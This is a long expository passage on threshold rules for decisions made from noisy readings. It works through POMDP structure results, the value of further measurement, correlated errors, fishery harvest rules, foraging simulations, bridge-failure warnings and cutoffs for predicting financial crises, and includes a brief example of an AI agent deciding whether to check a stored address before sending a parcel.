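Shiryaev's rule solves one of a broader class of problems in which the true state changes over time and the decision-maker sees it only through noisy readings. These problems are usually modeled as partially observed Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. Williams and Brown (2022) explain in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* that a manager who cannot see the true state has to choose an action for each belief state instead of for each state. A belief state is the set of probabilities the manager assigns to the possible states. With two states, it is just the posterior probability of danger.

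The best policy for a POMDP can be very hard to compute. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, gives conditions that guarantee a simple form. The simplest case has two states and a choice between continuing and stopping for good. If stopping is best when danger is certain, and the expected loss from stopping is linear in the posterior probability of danger, the best policy is to stop whenever that probability passes a single cutoff.

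The proof relies on the fact that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off on average. Suppose stopping is best at posteriors of 60 and 90 percent, and the current posterior is 75 percent. Suppose also that a free clue would move the posterior to 60 or 90 percent with equal probability. The decision-maker would stop after either result, so the clue is useless and stopping must already be best at 75 percent. The posteriors at which stopping is best therefore form an unbroken range. Since that range includes certainty, it runs from some cutoff up to 100 percent.

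This argument holds for any noise distribution. With the Cauchy noise described earlier, a very high reading was weak evidence of danger, and no single cutoff on the reading was optimal. A cutoff on the posterior still works because Bayes' rule weights each reading correctly. Krishnamurthy also shows that a cutoff remains optimal when the penalty for delay grows exponentially, but the cutoff then applies to a version of the posterior that gives extra weight to costly delays.

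Krishnamurthy's result for two states requires more conditions when the decision-maker can act repeatedly, for instance by repairing a machine that may break again.

- The readings have a monotone likelihood ratio, and the choice of action does not affect their accuracy.
- A system in danger now is at least as likely to be in danger at the next step as one that is safe now.
- For every action, the immediate cost is at least as high in danger as in safety.
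- The advantage of the stronger action, both in immediate cost and in its effect on the next state, is at least as great in danger as in safety.

Replacing a machine usually gains more when the machine is worn, because a new machine costs the same whatever the condition of the old one, while a worn machine costs more to run than a sound one. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) similarly puts its cutoff on a predicted risk that is recalculated from the belief state as data arrive.

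The last condition can also fail in maintenance. Suppose a factory has one chance to service a pump before a long production run. The service costs 2 and a breakdown costs 10. A sound bearing will last without service, a worn one will last only if serviced, and a cracked one will fail either way. Service is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the bearing is worn exceeds 20 percent. As evidence of damage builds up, that probability rises, then falls as a crack becomes more likely. The factory should service the pump when the probability of damage is in a middle range, but not when it is lower or higher, so no single cutoff on that probability is right.

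This example has three states, so a single number cannot describe the posterior. For stopping problems of this kind, Krishnamurthy gives conditions under which a curve separates the beliefs at which it is best to stop from those at which it is best to continue. He described finding similar conditions for more general problems with three or more states as an open problem.

He also gives an exception with only two states. A manager sees the decisions of a series of inspectors but not their gauge readings, and each inspector sees the earlier decisions. Once those decisions point strongly enough in one direction, every later inspector follows them regardless of the reading, and the manager learns nothing more by waiting. The manager may therefore do best to stop at one posterior but wait at a somewhat higher one, where the next inspector's decision would still depend on a reading.

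### When another measurement is worth its cost

Wald's test has a middle region in which the decision-maker takes another reading instead of acting or dropping the case, because a reading is worth most when the decision is in doubt. In the two-state model with K = 1 and L = 9, acting becomes worthwhile at a posterior of 10 percent. The table shows the value of one more reading with σ = 0.5 at different posteriors.

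| Posterior before the reading | Expected loss if deciding now | Expected loss after one more reading | Value of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.090 | 0.066 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.286 | 0.614 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.150 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.006 |

If the reading costs 0.05, it is worth taking when the posterior is between about 1.6 and 71 percent. A higher cost narrows this range, as it did for the option to defer. The range disappears if the reading costs more than 0.614.

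*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same choice for AI agents that rely on stored information. In the paper's example, an agent has a customer's address from sixty days ago and must decide whether to check it before sending a parcel. The address is equally likely to be wrong whether the parcel contains a bundle of documents or something valuable, but only the valuable parcel may justify a check.

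Their model has three options: proceed, check or decline. Suppose the address has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, declining costs 1, and a check costs 0.2 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. The agent should proceed without checking if a wrong delivery would cost less than about 4.2, check if it would cost between 4.2 and 62, and decline without checking above that.

If a wrong delivery costs less than 2, even a free check is worth nothing, because a bad result would raise the chance of a wrong address only to 50 percent and the agent would still send the parcel. The check is also worth nothing if a wrong delivery costs more than 82, because a good result lowers that chance only to 1.2 percent, which is still too high to send the parcel. A perfectly reliable check would still be worth 0.2, however valuable the parcel.

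Considering checks one at a time can undervalue them. Two checks may each be too weak to change the decision alone but strong enough together, so Wang and colleagues look two steps ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. In simulated tasks, their method spent 34 percent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither policy approved a harmful action.

Monitoring and action can also draw on the same budget. Nicol and Chadès (2012), in *Which States Matter?*, modelled the management of sea otters off Washington State. In the model, the best action is to bring in more otters when the population is below about 500, and to limit the damage from oil spills when it is above that. Near this threshold, an ordinary count is right only half the time. The best policy is to assume at first that the population is small, and to pay for intensive monitoring when the counts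 conflict and either action might be right. If monitoring costs as much as the other actions, it is never worthwhile.

In the long run, over years 20 to 40 of the simulations, managers who took every count at face value did as well as those who allowed for error. The otter population grows quickly and recovers from mistakes. Nicol and Chadès warn that the result does not hold for every species.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

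All of these gains assume that each reading brings a fresh error. Readings from one instrument often share part of their error, because the instrument has a single calibration and a single location. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two readings. When ρ is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a common part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n readings shrinks only the separate part, so the variance of the average is

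ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The variance of the averaged readings can never fall below ρσ², so even an unlimited number of readings is no more informative than 1/ρ independent ones. The table shows the effect on the average loss in the two-state model, with σ = 1, a base rate of 10 percent, K = 1 and L = 9.

| Number of readings | Average loss, independent errors | Average loss, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
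| 5 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Readings taken closer together also tend to have more similar errors, so reading a gauge every minute instead of every hour gives sixty times as many numbers but may add little information.

A decision-maker who overlooks the correlation will be far too confident. In Wald's test, if the error shared by all the readings is above 0.5, the average reading in a safe case falls past the midpoint between the two states. The running total then drifts towards the dangerous limit, and more readings make the wrong answer more certain. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, this happens in 13 percent of safe cases, and setting the limits further apart cannot bring the false-alarm rate below that.

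Looking for a change by comparing new readings with a long earlier record cancels any constant error. If a gauge always reads 0.4 too high, both the record and the new readings include the same 0.4. The comparison does not protect against an error that appears later, such as sensor drift, because it looks just like a change in the system.

The other remedy is to add a second instrument whose errors have different causes. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, and its readings also share an error with ρ = 0.2, but this shared error is independent of the first instrument's. Five readings from each then give an average loss of 0.21, which is lower than the first instrument could reach alone with any number of readings.

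## Simulations that compare cutoffs with better policies

In the two-state model, regret is easy to calculate because no decision affects the next. When a decision changes the system that the next reading will measure, as a catch changes a fish stock, researchers usually have to simulate the system under each rule and compare the results. Fisheries are a useful first example because their managers have a threshold rule that is optimal when measurement is perfect, and theorists have disagreed since the 1980s about how measurement error should change it.

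### Constant escapement

Each year a fishery manager estimates the stock, the total weight of fish in the sea, and sets a quota. Under a constant-escapement rule, the quota is the amount by which the estimate exceeds a fixed cutoff. A low estimate is the sign of danger here, so the manager allows no fishing when the estimate is below the cutoff. The rule is named for the fish that escape the nets, whose total weight is meant to be the same every year.

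A standard population model shows why the rule works. Measure the stock as a percentage of the largest one that the habitat can support, and let s be the stock left after fishing. In the logistic model, with a growth rate of 0.75, next year's stock is

f(s) = s + 0.75s(1 − s/100)

The second term is the growth, which is greatest at s = 50, where it is 18.75. A unit of fish caught now is worth 1. A unit left in the sea adds f′(s) units to next year's stock, and the fleet can catch those then. If a catch next year is worth γ times as much as a catch now, the fleet should keep fishing until

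γf′(s) = 1

The solution is 50 if γ is 1 and 46.5 if γ is 0.95. This year's stock does not appear in the condition, so the best amount to leave is the same whether the stock is 60 or 90.

Colin Clark showed in 1973 that constant escapement is optimal when the manager knows the stock and growth is predictable. In 1979 William Reed proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best cutoff stays the same when growth varies at random. Random growth multiplies f(s) by a factor that averages 1, so the expected value of the fish left in the sea doesn't change. The manager also sees the actual stock before setting the next quota. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives a recent form of the theorem: the best catch from a stock x is the larger of x − x* and zero, where x* is the cutoff.

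Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018) explain in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* that the rule is mostly confined to salmon, whose numbers may be easier to estimate. Many other US fisheries have a total allowable catch. Their managers start from the fishing rate that should give the maximum sustainable yield, then lower the limit to allow for errors in the stock assessment. They may lower it again because actual catches can differ from reported ones. Such a limit shrinks with the stock but never closes the fishery completely.

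### The measurement paradox

Reed's theorem implies that unpredictable growth calls for no extra caution, which seems to conflict with the precautionary principle. In 1986 Clark and G. P. Kirkwood pointed out that the theorem relies on the manager knowing the stock exactly before setting the quota. When they dropped that assumption, they found that greater uncertainty could justify larger catches. Sethi and colleagues largely confirmed this in 2005 with a different model. Memarzadeh and Boettiger know of no fishery that has deliberately followed this advice.

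They trace the paradox to mathematical shortcuts. Clark and Kirkwood could not solve the full problem, so they assumed that the manager learns the exact size of the remaining stock at the end of each season. This removes most of the measurement error, because mistakes can't build up from year to year. According to Memarzadeh and Boettiger, Sethi and colleagues made a different flawed assumption, and several other researchers considered only constant-escapement rules from the start.

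Clark and Kirkwood's assumption can lead to larger catches, as the shrinkage correction from the well example shows. Suppose the manager knows that the fleet left exactly 50 last year. The forecast for this year is 68.75, with a standard deviation of about 10 from random growth. A survey with an error of the same size gives a reading of 48. Constant escapement applied to that reading would close the fishery. But the best estimate of the stock is about 58, halfway between the forecast and the reading, so a catch of 8 is reasonable. A manager who has only past surveys has less reason to dismiss a low reading, since those surveys may have been too high.

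Without the shortcut, the problem is a POMDP, and the manager must act on a belief that combines all the readings so far. Memarzadeh and Boettiger give the example of a stock that measures 51, 54, 49, 51 and 75 in five successive years. With a cutoff of 50, constant escapement gives quotas of 1, 4, 0, 1 and 25. Given the earlier surveys, the last reading is probably too high. If the estimate from those surveys is 52 with a standard deviation of 6, and the new survey has an error of 8, the best combined estimate is about 60. A quota of 10 would then leave about 50.

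Under the policy they calculated, when a reading roughly matches the earlier evidence, the best catch is about the same as it would be without measurement error, or slightly smaller. When the reading is surprisingly high, the catch should rise cautiously. The catch should be larger than under perfect measurement only when earlier evidence points to a much bigger stock than the latest reading does. The earlier papers had found a real effect but made it look like a general rule.

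### Three policies for a simulated fishery

Memarzadeh and Boettiger tested the policies on a simulated stock that follows the logistic model with a growth rate of 0.75. (Their printed equation omits the first s in f(s). As printed, the stock would die out even without fishing.) Random variation in growth has a standard deviation of 15 percent, and measurement error is 0, 10 or 15 percent. They consider this range of measurement error conservative, because one recent analysis put the average error in real stock assessments at about 36 percent.

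They ran 100 simulations for each policy at each level of error, and valued a catch at 95 percent of what the same catch would have been worth a year earlier. The three policies were constant escapement based on the latest reading, a catch limit at 80 percent of the level for maximum sustainable yield, and the POMDP policy. They computed the POMDP policy with SARSOP, an approximate method from robotics that can handle hundreds of possible states.

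| Policy | Average stock without measurement error | Average stock with 15 percent error | Value of the catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant escapement | Close to the most productive size | Lowest of the three, with extinction in many runs | Highest possible without error, but falls sharply and ends below the catch limit |
| 80 percent catch limit | Well below the most productive size | Lower still | Below the highest possible at every level of error, with little change |
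| POMDP policy | Close to the most productive size | Still close to it | Near the highest possible at every level of error |

The catch limit keeps its value even though the stock shrinks under it, because most collapses come late and discounting gives little weight to distant losses. It would look worse with a lower discount rate.

Calculating the POMDP policy requires an estimate of the measurement error, but overestimating the error did little harm. When Memarzadeh and Boettiger calculated the policy for an error of 15 percent and then simulated perfect measurements, the stock was almost the same as under constant escapement, which is optimal in that case. Using constant escapement amounts to assuming that the error is zero, and that assumption led to much larger losses when measurements were noisy. In this model, at least, a manager who is unsure how noisy the surveys are should assume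 more noise rather than less.

Memarzadeh and Boettiger blame the collapses on the difference between setting a quota too low and setting it too high. A manager can raise a low quota the next year but can't bring back an extinct stock, and sooner or later several surveys in a row will overestimate the stock.

Ordinary errors do surprisingly little damage in this model, however. If the fleet leaves 50 − e instead of 50, the year's growth is

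18.75 − 0.0075e²

The loss is therefore 0.75 whether the fleet leaves 10 too few or 10 too many. Even if every survey read 30 percent too high and growth were steady, the fishery would settle at about 35 left after fishing and an annual catch of about 17. The fleet would wipe out a typical stock of 69 in one season only if the survey read 119 or more, which is 73 percent too high.

How often that happens depends on the form of the error, which Memarzadeh and Boettiger describe in two ways. In one place, its standard deviation is a percentage of the true stock, so an overestimate of 73 percent is almost five standard deviations, which is too rare to explain many extinctions. In another, the standard deviation is the same at every stock size. With a standard deviation of 15 units, an error large enough to wipe out a typical stock would occur about once in 2,300 years. The paper also gives a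 version in which the random variation in growth doesn't shrink with the stock, so a bad year could wipe out a stock that was already small. The finding that constant escapement performs worse under noise is therefore more certain than the size of the loss, which depends on rare errors and on what happens to very small stocks.

The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to keep the cutoff but apply it to an estimate based on all the readings. Suppose that random growth and measurement error each have a variance of w, and let v be the variance of the estimate. Near s = 50, an error in last year's estimate carries over in full, because f′(50) = 1. The variance of the forecast is therefore v + w, and combining the forecast with a new reading gives

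v = (v + w)w/(v + 2w)

The solution is v = 0.618w. Using the earlier readings cuts the variance by about 38 percent, and the average loss from ordinary errors falls from about 4 percent of the annual catch to 2.6 percent. Because the loss formula is symmetrical, 50 is still the right target for the estimated stock as long as extinction is very unlikely. Memarzadeh and Boettiger did not test this rule, so it isn't clear how much of the POMDP policy's advantage comes from better estimates and how much from a more flexible response to them.

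### Argentine hake and European plaice

Memarzadeh and Boettiger applied the same three policies to historical records for Argentine hake and European plaice. They fitted the logistic model to estimates of the stock and catch, assumed a measurement error of 10 percent, and calculated what each policy would have recommended each year. The actual catch was almost always higher than all three recommendations.

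The hake stock declined persistently. Constant escapement and the POMDP policy would both have closed the fishery quickly, while the 80 percent limit would have allowed fishing to continue at a lower level. When the stock recovered slightly in 1995, constant escapement would have raised the catch immediately, and the POMDP policy would have raised it by less.

The plaice stock was more volatile. Over five decades, the recommended catch under constant escapement followed almost every swing in the estimates, including a doubling in the mid-1980s, while the 80 percent limit barely moved. The POMDP policy roughly matched whichever of the other two was lower, so it cut catches promptly when the stock fell but raised them only modestly when it appeared to grow.

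This exercise shows how the policies respond to real fluctuations, but not how the stocks would have fared under them, because the historical stock in each year reflects the catches fleets took. If managers had closed the hake fishery early, the later readings would have been different.

### Simple harvest rules and learned policies

Williams and Brown report that Memarzadeh and colleagues later extended the comparison to multiple species. POMDP policies avoided unintended extinctions and consistently raised recovery rates in depleted stocks.

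Unlike a real manager, the simulated manager in the 2018 study had a correct model of the population. In *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis* (2023), Williams and Brown treat ignorance of how a system works as a separate problem from poor measurement. A manager who doesn't know which of several models is right has to track the probability of each, and the best action depends on those probabilities as well as on the stock.

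Fish populations with the same total weight may also call for different catches, since one may consist of a few large fish and another of many small ones. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) simulates walleye in the lakes of Alberta, Canada, with 20 age groups. In the simulation, 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish survive in 2.5 percent of years. A survey measures the weight of the stock, and sometimes the average weight of a fish, each with an error of 10 percent.

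Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared four kinds of fishing rule in 1,000-year simulations. The simplest takes the same share of the fish every year. The second is a precautionary rule of the kind the Canadian government recommends. It bans fishing when the stock is below 40 percent of a reference level, then raises the permitted share in a straight line until the stock reaches 80 percent. The third has the same shape, but a computer search sets the two cutoffs and the maximum share. The fourth is a neural network trained by trial and error to set the share taken after each reading.

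The optimized rules did considerably better than the standard settings. Knowing the average weight of a fish helped when the goal was to catch large trophy fish, but not when it was the largest total catch or a steadier one, for which the weight of the stock was apparently enough. The third rule is the most relevant to choosing a cutoff, because it shows how well a simple rule can perform once its settings are fitted to the system.

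*Pretty darn good control* (2023) compares constant escapement and a constant fishing rate with a learned policy, using 100 test runs for each model. It reports its most compelling results in the most complicated case, which has three species, two fisheries and conditions that change over time. The proof that constant escapement is optimal does not cover that case, so a simple rule could perform worse than a learned policy there even with perfect measurement.

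A learned policy may be far from optimal, so the margin by which it beats a cutoff is only a lower bound on the cutoff's regret. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a better design for a simple fishery, which includes the best policy, calculated on a grid of 50 stock sizes and 25 catches, and a rule that takes the same catch at every step. Comparing a learned policy with the best one shows how much it could still improve, and comparing it with the constant-catch rule shows whether learning was worth the effort.

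### Foraging with unreliable labels

The smoke detector principle concerns animals for which a missed predator is far worse than a missed meal. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) simulates such animals at different levels of noise. Each run starts with 50 agents, 150 items of food and 20 stationary predators at random positions in a square, and lasts for up to 750 steps. The agents use energy as they move, gain it by eating, and die if they run out of it or touch a predator.

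Szczecina compared three policies for an agent that always responds to the nearest object it can see. The agent receives a label, "food" or "predator", which is wrong with a probability between 0 and 0.5, and a second noisy signal whose average differs between food and predators. Bayes' rule combines the two into a probability that the object is food.

- **Trust the label.** The agent approaches anything that appears to be food and avoids anything that appears to be a predator.
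- **Use a confidence cutoff.** The agent approaches or avoids an object only if it is more than 65 percent confident of what the object is. Otherwise it takes a step in a random direction.
- **Look again.** When its confidence is below 65 percent, the agent spends time and energy on a more accurate observation before deciding.

Szczecina ran each policy with 20 random seeds at each error rate. With an error rate of 0.1 or less, agents survived about 700 steps under all three policies. Agents that trusted the label lasted about 650 steps at an error rate of 0.2, but only about 200 at 0.5. Survival declined more slowly under the confidence cutoff, and agents that looked again lived longest at every error rate.

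In a second set of runs, the chance of mistaking a predator for food was 1.5 times the error rate, so at an error rate of 0.5, three quarters of predators were labeled "food". The confidence cutoff gave much less protection than before, and at that rate agents using it survived about as briefly as those that trusted the label. This is unsurprising if agents still misread food at the original rate, because predators are then more likely than food to be labeled "food" once the rate passes 0.4, which makes the label evidence of a predator.

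At high error rates, predators killed nearly all the agents that trusted the label. Agents that looked again were more likely to starve, because observation takes time and energy, but they still lived longer and ate more on average.

These results show that one particular cutoff can help, but not how close it comes to the best one. Szczecina calculated no optimal policy and used the same 65 percent cutoff at every error rate. The agents also assume that food and predators are equally common, although 88 percent of the objects are food at the start of a run. When an agent is 65 percent confident under that assumption, its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.86 in favour of food. Given that starting mix, the same evidence makes the probability of food 93 percent. The agents were therefore much more cautious than the stated cutoff suggests, and a different cutoff might have done better.

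It is also unclear whether the first policy used as much information as the confidence cutoff. In one description, its agents choose whichever identity is more probable given both signals, while in another they act directly on the label. If they ignored the second signal, the cutoff's advantage came partly from using more information. The third policy certainly used more, because it could buy a better observation.

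### Recalculating the cutoff for a bridge

Li and colleagues compare two versions of the same threshold rule for closing a damaged bridge, rather than comparing a cutoff with a different kind of policy. Both apply a cutoff to the predicted risk, the probability that the bridge will fail within a chosen period if it stays open. One keeps the cutoff that was best at the start, while the other recalculates it whenever new sensor data arrive.

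1. Use the new data to update the probabilities of the bridge's possible conditions, such as different crack depths.
2. Simulate many possible futures in which the bridge stays open. For each, record the predicted risk at every step and the time of failure, if the bridge fails.
3. For each possible cutoff, find out whether the warning or the failure would come first in each simulated future, and add up the resulting costs.
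4. Choose the cutoff with the lowest average cost, and close the bridge if today's predicted risk is at or above it.

The third step needs no new simulations, because the cutoff determines only when a simulated future ends. A computer can therefore test every useful cutoff on the same set of futures. This was fast enough that Li and colleagues suggest near real-time updates are feasible.

They also prove that recalculating can't have a higher expected cost than any fixed cutoff, under these assumptions.

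- The monitoring period is finite and the costs have an upper limit.
- The manager can calculate expected costs exactly.
- The models of damage, sensors, risk and costs stay the same throughout.
- The same range of cutoffs is available at every decision.
- Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior, so the predicted average future cost is the true one.

The proof works backwards from the last decision, where the recalculated cutoff is best by construction. At any earlier decision, the manager starts with the cutoff that would be best if it stayed in place for the rest of the period. If the predicted risk is above that cutoff, the bridge closes and the cost is the same whether the cutoff is fixed or recalculated. If the risk is lower, the bridge stays open and more data arrive. The manager could then keep the old cutoff, so changing it makes sense only if the new one's expected cost is no higher.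 Recalculation can still do worse for a particular bridge, since the result concerns averages.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice because the manager has to estimate the average costs from a limited number of simulations, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be low partly by luck. The proof covers only comparisons with fixed cutoffs, so another kind of rule might do better than both versions.

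The main test was a steel lifting bridge in Sweden. Sixteen strain gauges recorded a series of openings, and a truss member partly cracked during the 58th. Li and colleagues put the expected cost at €3.31 million with the cutoff fixed at the start of monitoring and €1.287 million with the cutoff recalculated, a saving of 61 percent. They estimated that the fixed cutoff would have given no warning for at least 50 months, compared with 24 for the recalculated one.

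The saving is calculated from the model's estimates, not from actual spending. For each decision, Li and colleagues also used readings from the next five openings in place of a forecast, though a manager would not have had those readings at the time. They acknowledge that this makes the test a retrospective demonstration. The costs appear to come from an analysis of the 58th opening, when the crack occurred. If so, they reflect the benefit of recalculating after a bridge has been damaged, and the average benefit over many sound bridges would be smaller.

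The optimized cutoffs are hard to explain. By the paper's figures, closing the bridge for a year costs about €4.3 million, and a failure without warning costs about €22 million. For a single decision, the rule K/(K + L) would justify closure at a failure probability of about 20 percent, but the optimized cutoffs near the damaged member were about 0.06 percent. Li and colleagues describe the best cutoff as roughly the point where the cost of an unnecessary response equals the expected loss from failure, but these numbers do not fit that description. This mismatch is a reason to rely more on the proof than on the savings in euros.

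A second test, on a cable-stayed bridge in China, used forecasts instead of later data. The method gave a warning for one cable in the 53rd month, and inspectors found broken wires in that cable during the sixth year. The method gave no warning for a healthy neighbouring cable. These results are encouraging, but two cables are too few to estimate how often the method would miss damage or raise false alarms.

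### What each design can measure

The three studies answer different questions about cutoffs, partly because they apply the cutoff to different quantities.

| Study | The cutoff applies to | Main comparison | Levels of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | The latest reading | A nearly optimal policy that uses all the readings | Three |
| Foraging | The probability that an object is food | Trusting the label, or paying to look again | Label error from 0 to 0.5 |
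| Bridge | The predicted risk of failure | The same rule with a recalculated cutoff | Not varied |

Only the fishery study comes close to measuring regret at different levels of noise. Unlike the cutoff, its better policy uses past readings, and it can also respond to them more flexibly. The foraging study covers a wider range of noise and shows that the main cause of death can change as noise grows. But it doesn't include an optimal policy, so it can only rank the three policies that Szczecina chose.

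The bridge study more cleanly isolates what recalculation adds when damage and costs change over time, because both versions of the rule use the same data, models and costs. Under steady conditions, recalculation may add nothing, as with Shiryaev's rule, whose best cutoff on the posterior is constant. The study does not show how the benefit depends on sensor precision.

One simulation could separate these effects by running four rules on the same system at several noise levels. The rules would be a fixed cutoff on the latest reading, an adjusted cutoff on that reading, a cutoff on an estimate from all the readings, and the optimal policy. The difference in performance between the first two would be the gain from a better cutoff, and the difference between the second and third would be the gain from using earlier readings. Any difference between the last two would be the loss from using a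 threshold rule at all. The simulation should also be run with a wrong value for σ or a wrong model of the system, because a policy based on the model that generates the data has an advantage no real manager will have.

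## Setting a cutoff from limited data

Most of the simulated managers above knew how noisy their readings were. A real agency has to estimate the noise, the base rate and the losses, often from a few past dangers, and errors in those estimates carry over into the cutoff.

### Fitting the past

Suppose an agency has readings from nine past dangers and sets its cutoff just below the lowest. This rule would have caught all nine. But if the next danger is of the same kind, its reading is equally likely to take any rank among the ten, so at any level of noise there is a 1 in 10 chance that it will be the lowest and go undetected. With a base rate of 10 percent and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, misses alone do as much harm as 1.0 false alarms per decision on average, while stopping every time causes only 0.90.

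Estimating the base rate can cause as much trouble. Suppose the agency knows that σ is 0.5 and that a miss means a loss of 100, but has to estimate the base rate by counting the dangers in 20 past cases. If the true rate is 10 percent, 12 percent of such records contain no dangers. With such a record, the agency puts the base rate at zero and never stops, so it loses 10 per decision on average. The table gives the loss for several rules, averaged over all the records the agency might have.

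| How the agency sets the cutoff | Average loss |
|---|---|
| From the true base rate | 0.66 |
| From the share of dangers in 20 past cases | 1.82 |
| From the same count, plus one imaginary danger and one imaginary safe case | 0.69 |
| At 0.5, ignoring the records | 1.73 |
| Always stops | 0.90 |

The counting rule does worse than both crude rules, although it uses more information. Two thirds of its loss comes from records that contain no danger. Adding two imaginary cases, a correction that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, removes almost all the damage because the estimate can no longer be zero. The data were useful, but the agency had treated an estimate from a small sample as exact.

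### Early warnings of financial crises

Central banks have the same problem with financial crises, which are rare, costly and tend to hit many countries at once. An early-warning model turns economic indicators into a probability that a crisis will begin within a set period. When that probability passes a cutoff, the central bank considers preventive steps, such as making banks hold more capital. *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2021) compares three ways of choosing the cutoff.

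They measure the performance of a rule over N observations, each covering one country in one period, by the loss

μ × (missed pre-crisis periods)/N + (1 − μ) × (false alarms)/N

The weight μ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the policymaker cares about avoiding missed crises relative to false alarms. At μ = 0.8, missing a pre-crisis period is four times as bad as a false alarm. (One passage in the paper swaps the two weights, but its results apply μ to the misses.) With K = 1 − μ and L = μ, the general rule q > K/(K + L) gives a cutoff of 1 − μ, or 20 percent when μ = 0.8. An alternative loss function weights the two error rates instead of the number of errors. The best cutoff then also depends on how common crises are, which the central bank must also estimate.

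Analysts usually fit the model to past data and then choose the cutoff with the lowest loss on the same data. One alternative is to fix the cutoff at 1 − μ before looking at any data. The other is to weight pre-crisis periods by μ and other periods by 1 − μ when fitting the model, and then use a cutoff of 50 percent.

The main test used quarterly data from 28 countries between 1990 and 2010, with 14 indicators such as asset prices, credit and economic growth. A country counted as being in crisis when its index of financial stress was in the top tenth of that country's range, and the model was supposed to warn in each of the six quarters before a crisis. For every quarter from spring 2005 to spring 2009, Sarlin and von Schweinitz refitted the model and the optimized cutoff using only the information available then.

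The optimized cutoff was unstable. At μ = 0.8 it moved between about 13 and 28 percent, and these moves were not systematically linked to how often crises occurred. A country whose estimated risk stayed at 20 percent would have received a warning in some quarters and not in others. The next table gives the losses in the test period.

| μ | Fixed cutoff (1 − μ) | Loss, optimized cutoff | Loss, fixed cutoff | Loss, weighted model | Loss, better of always or never warning |
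|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.137 | 0.131 | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.262 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.234 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.212 | 0.190 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.027 |

The fixed cutoff did better at two of the four weights and worse at the other two. At 0.8, which Sarlin and von Schweinitz consider the most realistic weight, the fixed cutoff caught 117 of the 164 pre-crisis quarters with 146 false alarms, while the optimized one caught 104 with 132. Most of the extra correct warnings came early in the six-quarter window, when a central bank would have had more time to act. In Hong Kong, for example, the optimized cutoff would have given a warning only half a year before the crisis, and the fixed cutoff a year earlier than that.

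However, these counts are weak evidence that the fixed cutoff is more accurate. At μ = 0.8, the fixed cutoff produced warnings in 71 percent of pre-crisis quarters but in 78 percent of quiet ones, so the model was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing the two in this period. The fixed cutoff had a lower loss mainly because it produced more warnings when crises were unusually common. Two rules that issued warnings at random, each as often as one of the actual rules, would have differed in loss by almost the same amount. When Sarlin and von Schweinitz resampled the earlier data 1,000 times, the fixed cutoff did better in 71 percent of the samples at μ = 0.8.

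The last column of the table, in which all the models do badly, relies on hindsight. Before 2005, 19 percent of quarters were pre-crisis quarters. With that share and μ = 0.8, never warning would have lost 0.152 and always warning 0.162, so a central bank ignoring the model would have had a slight reason never to warn. In the test period, 47 percent of the scored observations were pre-crisis quarters, and never warning would have lost 0.374, far more than any of the models lost.

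A second test used monthly data on currency crises in 23 emerging economies from 1986 to 1996. Those crises were more evenly spread over time, and the optimized cutoff moved less. It also did better than the alternatives over a wider range of weights.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz repeated the comparison many times on simulated data, where the true process is known. As the number of observations grew from 100 to 10,000, the optimized cutoff approached 1 − μ, as theory predicts. The fixed cutoff had a lower average loss on new data, but most of the differences were not statistically significant, and its loss was lower in only slightly more than half of the runs. About half the time, chance errors in the old data move the optimized cutoff in a direction that suits the new data, but this lowers the loss by less than errors in the other direction raise it.

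Optimizing the cutoff can also make a worthless model look useful. In another simulation, where the indicators had no connection with crises, the optimized cutoff appeared to reduce the loss by 0.055 compared with ignoring the model when there were 100 observations. With 10,000 observations, the apparent reduction was only 0.0034.

In *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, an earlier version of the same work, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) claimed that the alternatives improve performance on new data. In the later version, they claim only similar or better performance, which fits the results more closely. The stronger argument for a fixed cutoff is that warnings change only when the estimated risk changes.

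A fixed cutoff, like any cutoff on a probability, relies on the model being accurate near the cutoff. If the model underestimates the risk there, a cutoff tuned on past data could correct for the error, provided the data included enough crises to reveal it.

### The case for simple rules

A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros (2012) used this comparison to argue for simpler bank regulation in *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole. Andrew Haldane was then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability.

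According to a summary by the Bank of England (2012), the speech argued against complex rules because they can require information that is very expensive to gather, predict unreliably when data are limited, and encourage defensive behaviour. The speech also compared how well different measures of a bank's strength predicted failure. The leverage ratio is a simple measure that divides a bank's capital by its total assets. The more complex risk-weighted measures count each asset according to its estimated risk. The leverage ratio and measures based on market prices predicted failure better than the risk-weighted measures and models with several indicators.

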